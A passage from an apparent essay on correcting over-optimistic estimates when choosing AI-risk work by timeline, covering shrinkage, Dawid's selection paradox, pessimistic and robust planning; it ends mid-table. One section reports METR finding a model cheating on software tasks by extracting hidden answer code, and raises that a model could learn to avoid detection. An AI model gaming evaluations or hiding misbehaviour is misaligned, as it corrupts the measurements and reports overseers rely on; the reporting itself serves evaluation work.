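The same error can mislead her about timing. If she overestimates takeover risk only for 2027, she will be too keen to aim takeover work at 2027 and trajectory work at later dates. Taylor and MacAskill recommend a split of this kind. They think takeover work probably has the most leverage if AI research is automated within 2 to 10 years, and trajectory work if it takes longer than 10. Both recommendations rest partly on their belief that a takeover is more likely on short timelines. They mention one reason to doubt this belief. Because today's models learn from human writing, they may be easier to train to respect human values than a later kind of AI.

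### Estimates for three dates

To compare V across dates, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all of the future's expected value comes from the chance of a near-best outcome. They split this chance into four probabilities, each conditional on avoiding a takeover and on success in the rows above it, and each made his or her own guesses:

| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
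|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who hold other values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
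| **Value of the future (V)** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

The bottom row shows the published results. Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14, and MacAskill's multiply to 0.042, but neither error changes the order of the years.

Some of the factors rest on further guesses. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all other countries, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance, with about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power. Together these give a risk of about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. By 2045, she thinks a coup in a dominant United States would be much less likely (7%), but she puts China's chance of dominance at 50%. These two changes are the main reason 2035 comes out best. She calls her numbers for the other three factors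 "illegible guesses".

### How easily the order changes

By Taylor's estimates, the future is worth 31% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, before rounding. Four errors of about 7% would close that gap, because 1.07⁴ is about 1.31. But one of her four factors for 2027 is 97%, which can't be 7% too low, since that would put the true figure above 100%. If that factor is right, the other three would each have to be about 9% too low. The two scenarios would be worth the same if the true figures were 83%, 62% and 55% instead of 76%, 57% and 50%.

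Now suppose that all eight of her factors for 2027 and 2035 are typically off by 20%, independently of each other. Measured in logarithms, the gap between the two dates is 0.27. The eight errors together have a standard deviation of 0.2 × √8, or 0.57. The chance that 2027 is truly better is then

Φ(−0.27/0.57) ≈ 32%

The two catastrophe factors are close to 100% and probably not off by that much. If they are exactly right, the chance that the ordering is wrong is 29%. MacAskill's ordering is somewhat more secure, with about a 21% chance of being wrong if all eight of his factors have errors of this size.

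Errors of 20% would also produce a table much like this one if the date made no difference. If V were the same in all three years, such errors would typically make the highest product about twice the lowest. The actual ratios are 1.75 for Taylor and 1.6 for MacAskill.

These calculations probably exaggerate the problem, because someone who is too pessimistic about one year is likely to be too pessimistic about the others. If Taylor's errors for the two dates have a correlation of 0.75, the chance that 2027 is actually better falls from 32% to 17%. MacAskill also ranks 2035 first, but his agreement isn't independent evidence, since he credits Taylor with one of the arguments behind his numbers.

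Taylor and MacAskill disagree far more about the level of V than about its order. MacAskill's figures are between a fifth and a third of Taylor's, mainly because he is stricter about which values are good enough. That difference hardly affects the choice of date, but it affects the choice between the two kinds of work. In the 2035 scenario, removing one percentage point of takeover risk is worth 0.0027 by Taylor's estimates and 0.0007 by MacAskill's.

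Before doing the calculation, Taylor and MacAskill thought the future would probably be worth more on longer timelines. They now say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put short timelines first. They consider the numbers less important than the idea of taking V into account.

### What a reversal would cost

If the two dates are about equally good, choosing the wrong one loses little, but the errors can be large enough that one date is clearly better. Suppose a researcher could remove the same amount of risk in either scenario, considers both equally likely and aims her work at 2035. With independent errors of 20%, 2027 would have been the better choice about a third of the time. In a typical case of this kind, she achieves 26% less than she could have. Her average loss over all cases, including those where she chose correctly, is about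 9%.

For most people, the order of V matters less than how much risk they can remove in each scenario. By Taylor's published figures, someone should aim at 2027 if she could remove at least 29% more risk there than in 2035. By MacAskill's, she would need to remove at least 54% more. Both think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition. If the order of V were reversed, those people should still work on short timelines. The reversal would matter more to a foundation saving its money for the 2030s, because it can't go back and spend that money in 2027.

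### The case for short timelines

Many people who work on AI risk think short timelines deserve more attention than their probability alone would justify. Their main argument is neglectedness. If advanced AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on its dangers, so each person's work makes more difference. If it takes another ten years, governments and large institutions will probably take the problem seriously, and much of the work will get done without today's specialists. A second argument is that a fast transition leaves less time to fix mistakes, so there is more risk to reduce.

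*Timelines to what?*, an essay that draws on arguments by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, adds that it is easier to do useful work on the near future, because we probably know which companies and countries would build the AI, roughly how they would train it and who would be in government. Anyone planning for 2045 has to guess all of this.

The main reply to the argument from neglectedness is that the people and money available also grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs some of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a funder's resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. She might also spend the money better by then, for instance by paying for many AI workers to do safety research.

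Which argument is stronger depends on how fast everyone else's spending grows. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending on the problem. If total spending grows tenfold by 2035, the funder's resources will achieve only 20% to 60% of what they would in 2027, even after growing. If it only doubles, they will achieve up to three times as much. This helps explain why Taylor and MacAskill recommend shorter timelines to researchers than to funders. A researcher who is ready now can't multiply her working hours by waiting, and a funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.

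Whether short timelines deserve more attention because they are riskier depends on how high the risk is overall. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists two considerations that both assume short timelines are riskier but lead to opposite conclusions. People who think the risk is low overall should concentrate on short timelines, where most of the danger is, while people who think it is very high should concentrate on long ones, where we have a real chance.

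We can see how both could be right by supposing that a project raises the odds of avoiding a takeover by 10%:

| | Takeover risk, short timelines | Risk removed | Takeover risk, long timelines | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 30% | 2.0 points | 10% | 0.8 points |
| Pessimist | 95% | 0.5 points | 80% | 1.6 points |

A project of this kind removes the most risk when the chance of a takeover is around 50%. The optimist and the pessimist agree that short timelines are more dangerous, but the optimist should work on short timelines and the pessimist on long ones, because that is where each puts the risk closer to 50%. So an error that raises the estimated risk in every scenario can still change the plan, because leverage doesn't rise steadily with risk. Nobody can check which of them is right about the level of risk, as with extinction-risk estimates in general.

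Another of Delaney's reasons to favour short timelines is that people who prepare for an early date can still change their plans if AI turns out to be slow, whereas people who prepare for a late date may have no time left if it arrives early. In favour of long timelines, he points out that many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, and that some work, such as building a movement or negotiating a treaty, takes years however many people do it. A future government may also be more willing to regulate AI than the Trump administration. He thinks the reasons for short timelines are slightly stronger and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one gives advanced AI a 30% chance of arriving.

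Delaney adds that using a single percentile is very simplistic and that in theory we should weigh the effects of our work across all timelines. It can't represent a project with large effects in two very different scenarios. He also thinks people should specialise, so that staff at AI companies focus on very short timelines and school pupils on long ones, even if they all accept the same forecast. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord warns against treating the uncertainty as permission to assume whichever date is most convenient.

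### Counting decisions instead of arrival dates

*Timelines to what?* proposes that planners ask when people will make the decisions that matter most, and not when AI will reach a particular milestone. Some of these decisions may come before the milestone and others years after it. The essay takes a rough distribution of "decision importance" that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation, multiplies each share by an estimate of leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

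| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The essay applies this to someone considering a master's degree in public policy. She would study in 2027 and 2028, then achieve 40% more each year through 2036 than she would without the degree. If she assumes that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options are equal, because seven years of work without the degree match five years that each count for 1.4. If she weights the years by decision importance alone, she gives up the 15% of the total that falls before 2029 and gains 40% of the 45% that falls from 2029 through 2036, which is 18%, so the degree is the better choice. With the final weights, she gives up 44% to gain 17%, so the degree is clearly the worse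 choice.

The leverage figures are weak because they come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the essay concedes that they may be totally wrong. But the multiplier doesn't have to be 3 for the degree to be the worse choice. Work before 2029 only needs to have more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. So the student mainly needs to know whether early work has any advantage at all, which people disagree about.

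The probability of early automation is also uncertain. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 had risen from about 15% to just under 30%, and he describes his guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable". If leverage is three times as high before 2029 as afterwards, this change raises the weight on the early scenario from 35% to about 55%. That could redirect a large part of a funder's budget, and it is a bigger shift than most errors in V would cause.

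### One measurement behind the forecasts

Many forecasts rely partly on *time horizons*, which METR, a research organisation, measures by giving AI models software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

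The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts. The last two columns of the table extend each reading to a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year. One column uses METR's older trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months. The other uses the recent pace of about tenfold a year from *METR Time Horizons*, which predicts that this pace will slow in 2026 or 2027.

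| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (95% interval) | One working year, at tenfold a year | One working year, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | September 2028 | November 2030 |
| Discard | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | December 2027 | April 2029 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | By May 2027 | By March 2028 |

Changing only the scoring rule moves the date by more than a year on the fast trend and by more than two and a half years on the slow one. More runs of the same tests wouldn't remove this difference, because the three rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves a task in the permitted way, but it may understate what the model could do without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with tasks it didn't solve. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with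 no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to the news site Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

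Time horizons feed directly into some prominent forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, originally used them to estimate how much computing power would produce an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of a new version of METR's measurements and results from three more models. For a planner who uses 2029 as a dividing line, as in the decision-importance example, the most likely outcome would have moved from one side of the line to the other.

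A single bad reading has less effect than the table suggests, because forecasters fit a trend to many models and can leave out a figure that METR itself distrusts. The AI Futures Project has since added evidence on how much AI speeds up work and on AI companies' revenue. But the tests are becoming less informative about the strongest models. In the original set, most of the tasks that determined the results took people eight hours or less, according to a METR progress report (2026). If the newest models can do nearly all the tasks, their scores can't show whether progress is continuing at the fast pace or the slow one.

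The cheating may also affect a planner's estimate of takeover risk, and therefore of leverage. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents of misbehaviour, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. So a planner can't tell from the rate of cheating alone whether to raise or lower her estimate of takeover risk.

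## Correcting the estimate

METR doesn't trust any of its three time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but forecasters still have to decide how much weight to give them. Planners often can't wait for a better number either, but they can adjust the one they have according to how unreliable it is.

### How far to move an estimate

Shrinkage combines an estimate with a *prior*, which describes what the planner expected before she saw the estimate. Suppose the true values of options like this one follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². The estimate V is the true value μ plus an independent normal error, which averages zero and has variance σ². A value of μ is plausible if it is close to both m and V. By Bayes' rule, its probability given V is proportional to

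exp(−(μ − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)² / 2σ²)

This is another bell curve, the *posterior*, and its mean is at its peak. The slope of the exponent is zero there:

(m − μ)/τ² + (V − μ)/σ² = 0

Solving for μ gives

adjusted estimate = m + α(V − m), where α = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction α is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between options. It is close to 1 for a precise estimate, which the correction hardly changes, and close to 0 for a very noisy one, which ends up near the prior mean.

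Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An estimate of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 3 gets an α of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so it becomes 0.3. An estimate of 1 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 gets an α of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so it becomes 0.8. A planner who uses the original estimates chooses the first option, even though its expected value is 0.5 lower than the second's.

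GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) gives an everyday example. The website BeerAdvocate averages each beer's reviews together with ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the average for the whole site. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. With v reviews, α is v/(v + 10), which is the shrinkage formula if the variance of single reviews is ten times the variance of the beers' true quality. The site doesn't explain why it uses ten imaginary reviews. The post's author, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, believes that the number used to be higher, and that lowering it let little-known beers overtake mainstream ones.

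### When shrinkage changes the choice

If every option has the same prior and equally reliable estimates, m and α are the same for all of them. The option with the highest estimate then also has the highest adjusted estimate, so shrinkage corrects the value the planner reports but doesn't change her choice. Suppose she has ten options, and the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 2.18, but the chosen option is worth 1.09 on average. Since α is a half, shrinkage lowers the average reported value to 1.09.

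The ranking reversed when estimates of 3 and 1 became 0.3 and 0.8 because the estimates were not equally reliable. Unequal priors can also reverse a ranking. For example, one project might have an estimate of 3 and belong to a type that averages 0, while another has an estimate of 2.5 and belongs to a type that averages 2. With an α of 0.5, the corrected estimates are 1.5 and 2.25.

An estimate and a well-known value also differ in reliability. A planner may have to choose between a project with an estimated value of 1, which shrinks to 0.5 after correction, and a safe alternative worth exactly 0.7. The 0.7 needs no correction, so she should take the alternative.

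### Why the adjusted estimate doesn't disappoint

Imagine all the occasions on which a planner might see one particular set of estimates. If her prior is right, the adjusted estimate of each option is its average true value over those occasions. She makes the same choice on all of them, because she chooses by the estimates alone. So the chosen option is worth, on average, exactly what its adjusted estimate promised. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* writes this as

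E[μₖ − μ̂ₖ] = E[E(μₖ | V) − μ̂ₖ] = 0

where k is the chosen option, μ̂ₖ its adjusted estimate and V the full set of estimates. The same reasoning shows that she chooses at least as well as anyone who uses the raw estimates. For any set of estimates, she takes the option with the highest average true value, so no other rule based on those estimates can do better on average.

Smith and Winkler explain the difference by what each average is conditioned on. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the planner doesn't know the true values when she decides. She knows the estimates, and an adjusted estimate is right on average given those.

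### The selection paradox

The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that, in a Bayesian analysis, the conclusion about an option is the same whether somebody picked it in advance or because it had the highest estimate. This seems to contradict the optimizer's curse, which gets worse as the number of options grows.

In *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, Senn (2008) simulated drug screening to check this. Each round had ten compounds, whose true effects had a variance of 1 and whose measurement errors had a variance of 4, so α was 0.2. In 500 rounds he drew a compound at random, and in another 500 he took the one with the highest measurement. The slope of true effects against measured effects was 0.19 for the random compounds and 0.20 for those with the highest measurements. In both cases, a measured effect of 3 means an expected true effect of 0.6.

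The planner doesn't need a separate adjustment for the length of the list, because a longer list produces a higher winning estimate, which already gets a larger correction. With Senn's numbers, the best of ten measurements averages 3.44 and shrinks to 0.69, while the best of 1,000 averages 7.25 and shrinks to 1.45.

Senn explains that anyone who uses this prior claims to know the whole distribution of true effects, as if she had already measured thousands of compounds perfectly, so the other nine measurements can't add to what she knows about it. They become informative if she is unsure how good this family of compounds is. Senn modelled this uncertainty by splitting the prior variance of 1 into a part between families and a part γ² within a family. The table applies his formula to a compound that measured 3 when the others in its family averaged 1, with an error variance of a half.

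| Variance within the family, γ² | Only compound tested | One of 5 | One of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.08 | 2.19 |

The other compounds' average of 1 is better than the expected 0, which is good news about the family, but it also makes a true effect far above 1 less likely if family members are similar. A researcher's answer depends on γ² only once she tests a second compound, and she can learn little about γ² from one family. In a comment on Senn (2013), in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, Dawid warned that selection can enormously increase the sensitivity of Bayesian conclusions to the prior, and that a convenient choice of prior may lead to conclusions nobody should believe.

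The paradox also doesn't cover selection among several estimates of the *same* quantity. Senn points out that a Bayesian has to allow for the selection if a laboratory splits 200 measurements of one compound into ten batches and reports only the best batch. The same applies to a consultant who runs ten forecasts for one project and hands over the most favourable.

### What a wrong prior does

The guarantee against disappointment holds only if the planner's prior matches how true values vary. The next table uses the earlier example of ten options whose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option is worth 1.09 on average in every row.

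| Prior that the planner uses | Reported value | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw estimate) | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 (correct) | 1.09 | 0 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 1.96 | 0.87 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.44 | −0.65 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 1.59 | 0.50 |

A very wide prior leaves most of the overstatement in place, even though it may seem the modest choice for someone who knows little. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* predicts that setting the prior too wide will be the usual mistake, since people express ignorance by widening their priors.

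None of the priors in the table changes the choice, because all ten estimates are equally reliable. In the example with estimates of 3 and 1, a wrong prior can change the choice. The noisy estimate ranks higher if the prior's standard deviation is set above about 2 instead of at 1, or its mean above about 0.7 instead of at 0.

With many comparable options, the planner can learn the prior from the estimates. The average estimate approximates the average true value. The variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus that of the errors, so if 200 estimates have a variance of 5 and she knows that the errors have a variance of 4, the true values have a variance of about 1. For shorter lists, Smith and Winkler suggest shrinking each estimate towards a weighted average of the prior mean and the mean of the estimates.

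### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Donors seldom have 200 comparable scores for charities. In a 2011 post, Karnofsky criticized donors who multiply a few rough guesses and act on the enormous expected value that results. He objected partly on grounds of common sense: someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit shouldn't walk past because of a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. He also worried about incentives, since a charity can keep a high theoretical estimate by not disclosing details that might lower it.

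His formal argument uses the shrinkage formula, which Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, worked out for the post. Suppose a stranger claims that giving him $10 would do X units of good, where a unit is the standard deviation of what one's actions normally achieve. The claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. With a prior mean of 0, the adjusted value is

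X / (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 is worth 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 is worth 0.001, so beyond a certain point larger claims deserve less attention. A donor who instead assumes a 99.99% chance that a claim of X is worthless may feel very cautious, but she still values it at 0.0001X, which grows without limit as X increases.

Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates but disagreed about the shape of the prior. A normal prior almost rules out extreme values, since it gives a less than 1 in 10²² chance that a true value is more than 10 standard deviations above the mean. Ord thinks neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution fits the stranger's claim. If true values follow a power law with a heavy enough tail, the adjusted value can keep rising as the claim grows, and Karnofsky's result no longer holds.

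Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the spread of the prior matters even for ordinary charities. He took a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for about $100, and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. The typical charity of this kind would then spend $260 per life saved if the middle 95% span a factor of 10 in cost-effectiveness, and $4,500 if they span a factor of 10,000.

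Karnofsky accepts that he can't write down the right prior. He thinks his intuition draws on far more information than he could name, and that a formula that omits most of it can be less accurate than his gut feeling. He therefore puts more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of argument support.

### When nobody knows the prior

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that correcting estimates with a prior isn't a solution. A company with long records of its forecasts and results can work out a prior. But for most charitable causes nobody has measured the results, and some causes are too new to have any. The essay calls the remedy a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for an answer that replaces a hard problem with a harder one. A planner who doesn't know how good her options are would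 have to know how good options of this kind generally are and how wrong her estimates tend to be.

The essay also rejects the usual substitutes. Treating all outcomes as equally likely sometimes works and sometimes fails badly, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". When asked for the chance that someone will build a computer emulation of a human brain in his lifetime, the author first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000. He sees no reason to treat such a number like the odds of a coin toss. He would call Karnofsky's intuitive method critical thinking rather than a Bayesian adjustment, because anyone who really had a prior could draw it and do the calculation.

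The objection is a good reason to distrust any exact correction, but it isn't a reason to use the raw estimate. Using the raw estimate is equivalent to assuming an infinitely wide prior, which is harder to defend than most. The planner may not need to know much about the prior. To choose between the estimates of 3 and 1, she only has to judge whether true values typically vary by more than 2. The objection is strongest where the answer depends entirely on something nobody can observe, as in the catastrophe-ranking simulation, where the corrected risk depended on the assumed minimum.

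A planner can correct an estimate without a formal prior, as GiveWell does for deworming. Its estimate relies on a trial by Miguel and Kremer, which found that childhood deworming raised adult income by 10%. According to Salisbury, a researcher at GiveWell, the organisation multiplies this by 0.13, reducing it to 1.3%, partly because the result seems too large given the small effects on schooling. GiveWell multiplies the measured effect of vitamin A supplements by 0.74, and makes almost no adjustment to the effect of seasonal malaria medicine because several good trials support it.

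With a prior mean of zero, a factor of 0.13 is correct if the error is typically 2.6 times as large as the spread of true effects, and a factor of 0.74 is correct if it is typically 0.6 times as large. GiveWell adjusts the inputs to its models one at a time, because its staff can judge what effect on income is plausible better than what final score is. It doesn't calculate its factors from the ratio of error to spread. If each adjusted input is right on average given the evidence, and the remaining errors are independent, Dawid's result means GiveWell doesn't need to correct again for having picked the top programmes.

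The inputs may not be that good. Salisbury acknowledges that GiveWell can't check the 0.13, because it never observes the true effect of deworming. He also reports that GiveWell had put too much trust in data on insecticide resistance. Its estimates for mosquito nets differed between countries largely because of these data, which it now thinks are mostly noise.

### Fresh data and split samples

A planner who can take a new, unbiased measurement of the chosen option doesn't need a prior. If she can't collect more data, she can split what she has, using one part to choose an option and the other to estimate the chosen option, as Deng and colleagues did with their experiments and Double Q-learning does with value estimates.

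Splitting makes the choice worse, because it uses less data. These are the averages for the ten options, where an estimate from all the data has an error with a standard deviation of 1:

| Method | Reported value | True value of the choice | Typical error of the second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and report with all the data | 2.18 | 1.09 | – |
| Choose with 80%, report with 20% | 1.03 | 1.03 | 2.24 |
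| Choose with half, report with half | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Choose with all, then collect as much again | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

An even split removes an average disappointment of 1.09 but gives up 18% of the value of the choice. An 80:20 split gives up only 6%, but the reported figure is then too noisy to be of much use for a single decision.

Analysts who train prediction models often use *cross-validation*, which splits the data several ways and averages the results. If they use the same averages to pick the best model and to report its accuracy, the reported accuracy is again too high. Van Hasselt found that even the widely recommended versions with five or ten splits can give poor estimates of the best option's value, and concluded that no method works well in every setting. No way of splitting the data corrects a mistake that a model makes in every sample, as the refugee simulation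 showed.

### Correcting the winner's own estimate

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops corrections for both estimates and confidence intervals that need neither a prior nor a second sample. An ordinary 95% interval covers the true value of an option chosen in advance 95% of the time. When the option is chosen for having the highest estimate among ten equally good options with independent errors, coverage falls to 78%. With 50 such options, it falls to 28%.

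A simple fix is to widen the interval until intervals of that width would cover the true values of all the options at once. With ten options, it extends 2.80 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. This is safe, but it makes the interval wider than necessary when one option is clearly ahead, and it doesn't correct the estimate itself.

Andrews and colleagues' main method uses the fact that the winner must have beaten the runner-up. With independent errors, the winning estimate follows a bell curve cut off at the runner-up's estimate. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the observed figure would be the median of that cut-off curve. It is therefore equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever option wins. For a winning estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1, the correction works out as follows:

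| Runner-up's estimate | Corrected estimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97 |
| 2 | 2.69 |
| 2.5 | 1.93 |
| 2.9 | −3.8 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction, but after a near tie the corrected estimate is implausibly low and the interval around it is very wide. The corrected estimate of −3.8 is no reason to switch to the runner-up, since the method corrects only the winner's estimate. Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid that keeps the corrected estimate within a wide range around the original. If that range covers all ten true values with 99.5% probability, the corrected estimate can't fall below about −0.5. But the hybrid loses the exact guarantee for each possible winner.

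### Calculating the bias of an optimised plan

An investor chooses portfolio weights from a continuous range, so her choice has no runner-up. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) derived a formula that uses the data behind the original choice to approximate the optimistic bias in such problems. Unlike cross-validation, it doesn't require solving the optimisation problem again.

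In the simplest case, a shop picks a stock level to minimise the average squared gap between stock and demand. The best level for n past days is their average demand. If demand has variance σ², the expected squared gap is σ²(1 − 1/n) on those days and σ²(1 + 1/n) on new ones, so the shop can remove the bias by adding 2σ²/n to the average from past days. If it fits p numbers instead of one, the correction is about p times as large. The formula generalises the Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to penalise models for the number of quantities they fit.

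We can test this kind of correction on the minimum-variance portfolios from the investment section. For p assets and 200 observations, the correction increases the perceived variance by a fraction 2p/200. All figures are multiples of the lowest achievable variance.

| Assets | Perceived variance | Corrected | Realised variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.33 |
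| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The correction removes most of the bias with 20 assets but only a third of it with 100, because it omits terms that are small only when the data far outnumber the fitted quantities. It also assumes that the plan changes smoothly with the data, so it doesn't suit a choice among a few separate projects. The correction doesn't change the investor's portfolio, but she can use the corrected figures to compare methods, since a method that fits more quantities gets a larger penalty.

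## Changing how the plan is chosen

A planner can also keep her estimates and change the rule she uses to choose. Picking the highest estimate gives an estimate based on four patients the same weight as one based on 400. Several other rules avoid this without a prior, but each can also make the choice worse.

### Pessimistic planning

A pessimistic planner gives each option an error bar b, wide enough that the true value very probably lies within b of the estimate. She then picks the option with the highest *lower confidence bound*, which is the estimate minus b. Suppose a hospital's records cover two treatments, and one patient's result typically varies by 10 points. With error bars of two standard errors, the records show:

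| Treatment | Patients | Estimated benefit | Error bar | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 10 | −1 |

A plug-in planner chooses B and a pessimistic one chooses A. If all the options had equally wide error bars, both planners would make the same choice.

As long as every true value lies within its error bar, the pessimistic rule guarantees that

regret ≤ 2 × (error bar of the truly best option)

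The pessimist chooses the option with the highest lower bound, so the chosen option is worth at least as much as the best option's lower bound. That bound is at most two error bars below the best option's true value, because the estimate may be one error bar too low and the rule subtracts another. The pessimist therefore loses at most twice the best option's error bar compared with choosing the best option. The plug-in planner can lose up to the best option's error bar plus the chosen option's. If A is truly best, these limits are 2 for the pessimist and 11 for the plug-in planner, who can lose a lot because of one barely tested treatment.

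If B is the best option, the pessimist's limit is 20, which guarantees little. If B is worth 9 and A is worth 6, she gives up 3 points on every patient. She also never finds out, because nobody receives B and so there are still few records on it.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared pessimism with plug-in planning and with optimism, which adds the error bar instead of subtracting it. They proved that all three have nearly the same worst-case regret and that none is best for every problem. Pessimism does well if at least one good option has plenty of data, while optimism does well under the stricter condition that every option worse than some good one has plenty of data.

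When there are ten options and a random five of them have plenty of data, pessimism has a smaller upper bound on regret than optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. With two options, the figure is only 50%. In simulations, Xiao and colleagues found that pessimism had the lowest actual regret in most problems once there were more than a few options. Optimism did better when the data included few trials of the best options. This can easily happen with new treatments, so the 99.6% figure doesn't apply to a hospital whose newest treatments are also its best.

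Pessimism is popular in offline reinforcement learning, where a program has to learn from a fixed set of records, such as past treatments or recorded driving, without trying anything out. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes a method that works backwards from the last step. At each step, the method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated value of every action, raises any negative result to zero (rewards can't be negative), and then chooses the action with the highest result.

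In the game that never gives a reward, with a discount of 0.9, errors of +1 or −1 made the estimated value drift up to 5. With a penalty of 1, no action can look better than its true value of 0, so there is no overestimate to pass backwards.

Jin and colleagues proved that the regret of this method is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy would meet along its path, so gaps in the data elsewhere don't matter. They also showed that no method has a much better worst case on problems with a certain linear structure. Xiao and colleagues dispute that this makes pessimism the optimal choice, because optimism and plug-in planning have nearly the same worst case in the simpler problems they studied. They argue that the advantage of pessimism is low regret whenever the best option's value is easy to predict.

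Programs that can still experiment usually do the opposite and add a bonus for uncertainty. If a poorly measured action turns out badly, the program takes one small loss and learns to avoid that action.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

*Distributionally robust optimisation* applies the same caution to plans of any kind. The planner writes down a set of probability distributions that she considers plausible, called the *ambiguity set*, and chooses the plan whose expected loss is lowest under the worst of them. In the notation of Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, she solves

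minimise over plans x: the highest E_P[loss(x, Z)] over all P in the ambiguity set

where Z stands for whatever she can't foresee. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, uses a set of possible outcomes instead and plans for the worst one. Kuhn and colleagues note that this can be too conservative, because it gives an outlandish outcome in the set as much weight as a likely one. They name the optimizer's curse as one reason for using ambiguity sets.

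Suppose a farmer can plant wheat, plant barley or rent out her land. Wheat earns 100 in a dry summer and 20 in a wet one, barley earns 70 and 50, and renting out the land earns 52 either way. Of the last 40 summers, 24 were dry, so she estimates the chance of a dry summer at 60%. Both crops earn less in a wet summer, so the worst distribution for either is the one with the lowest chance of a dry summer.

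| Plausible chance of a dry summer | Wheat, worst case | Barley, worst case | Letting | Choice | Regret if 60% is right |
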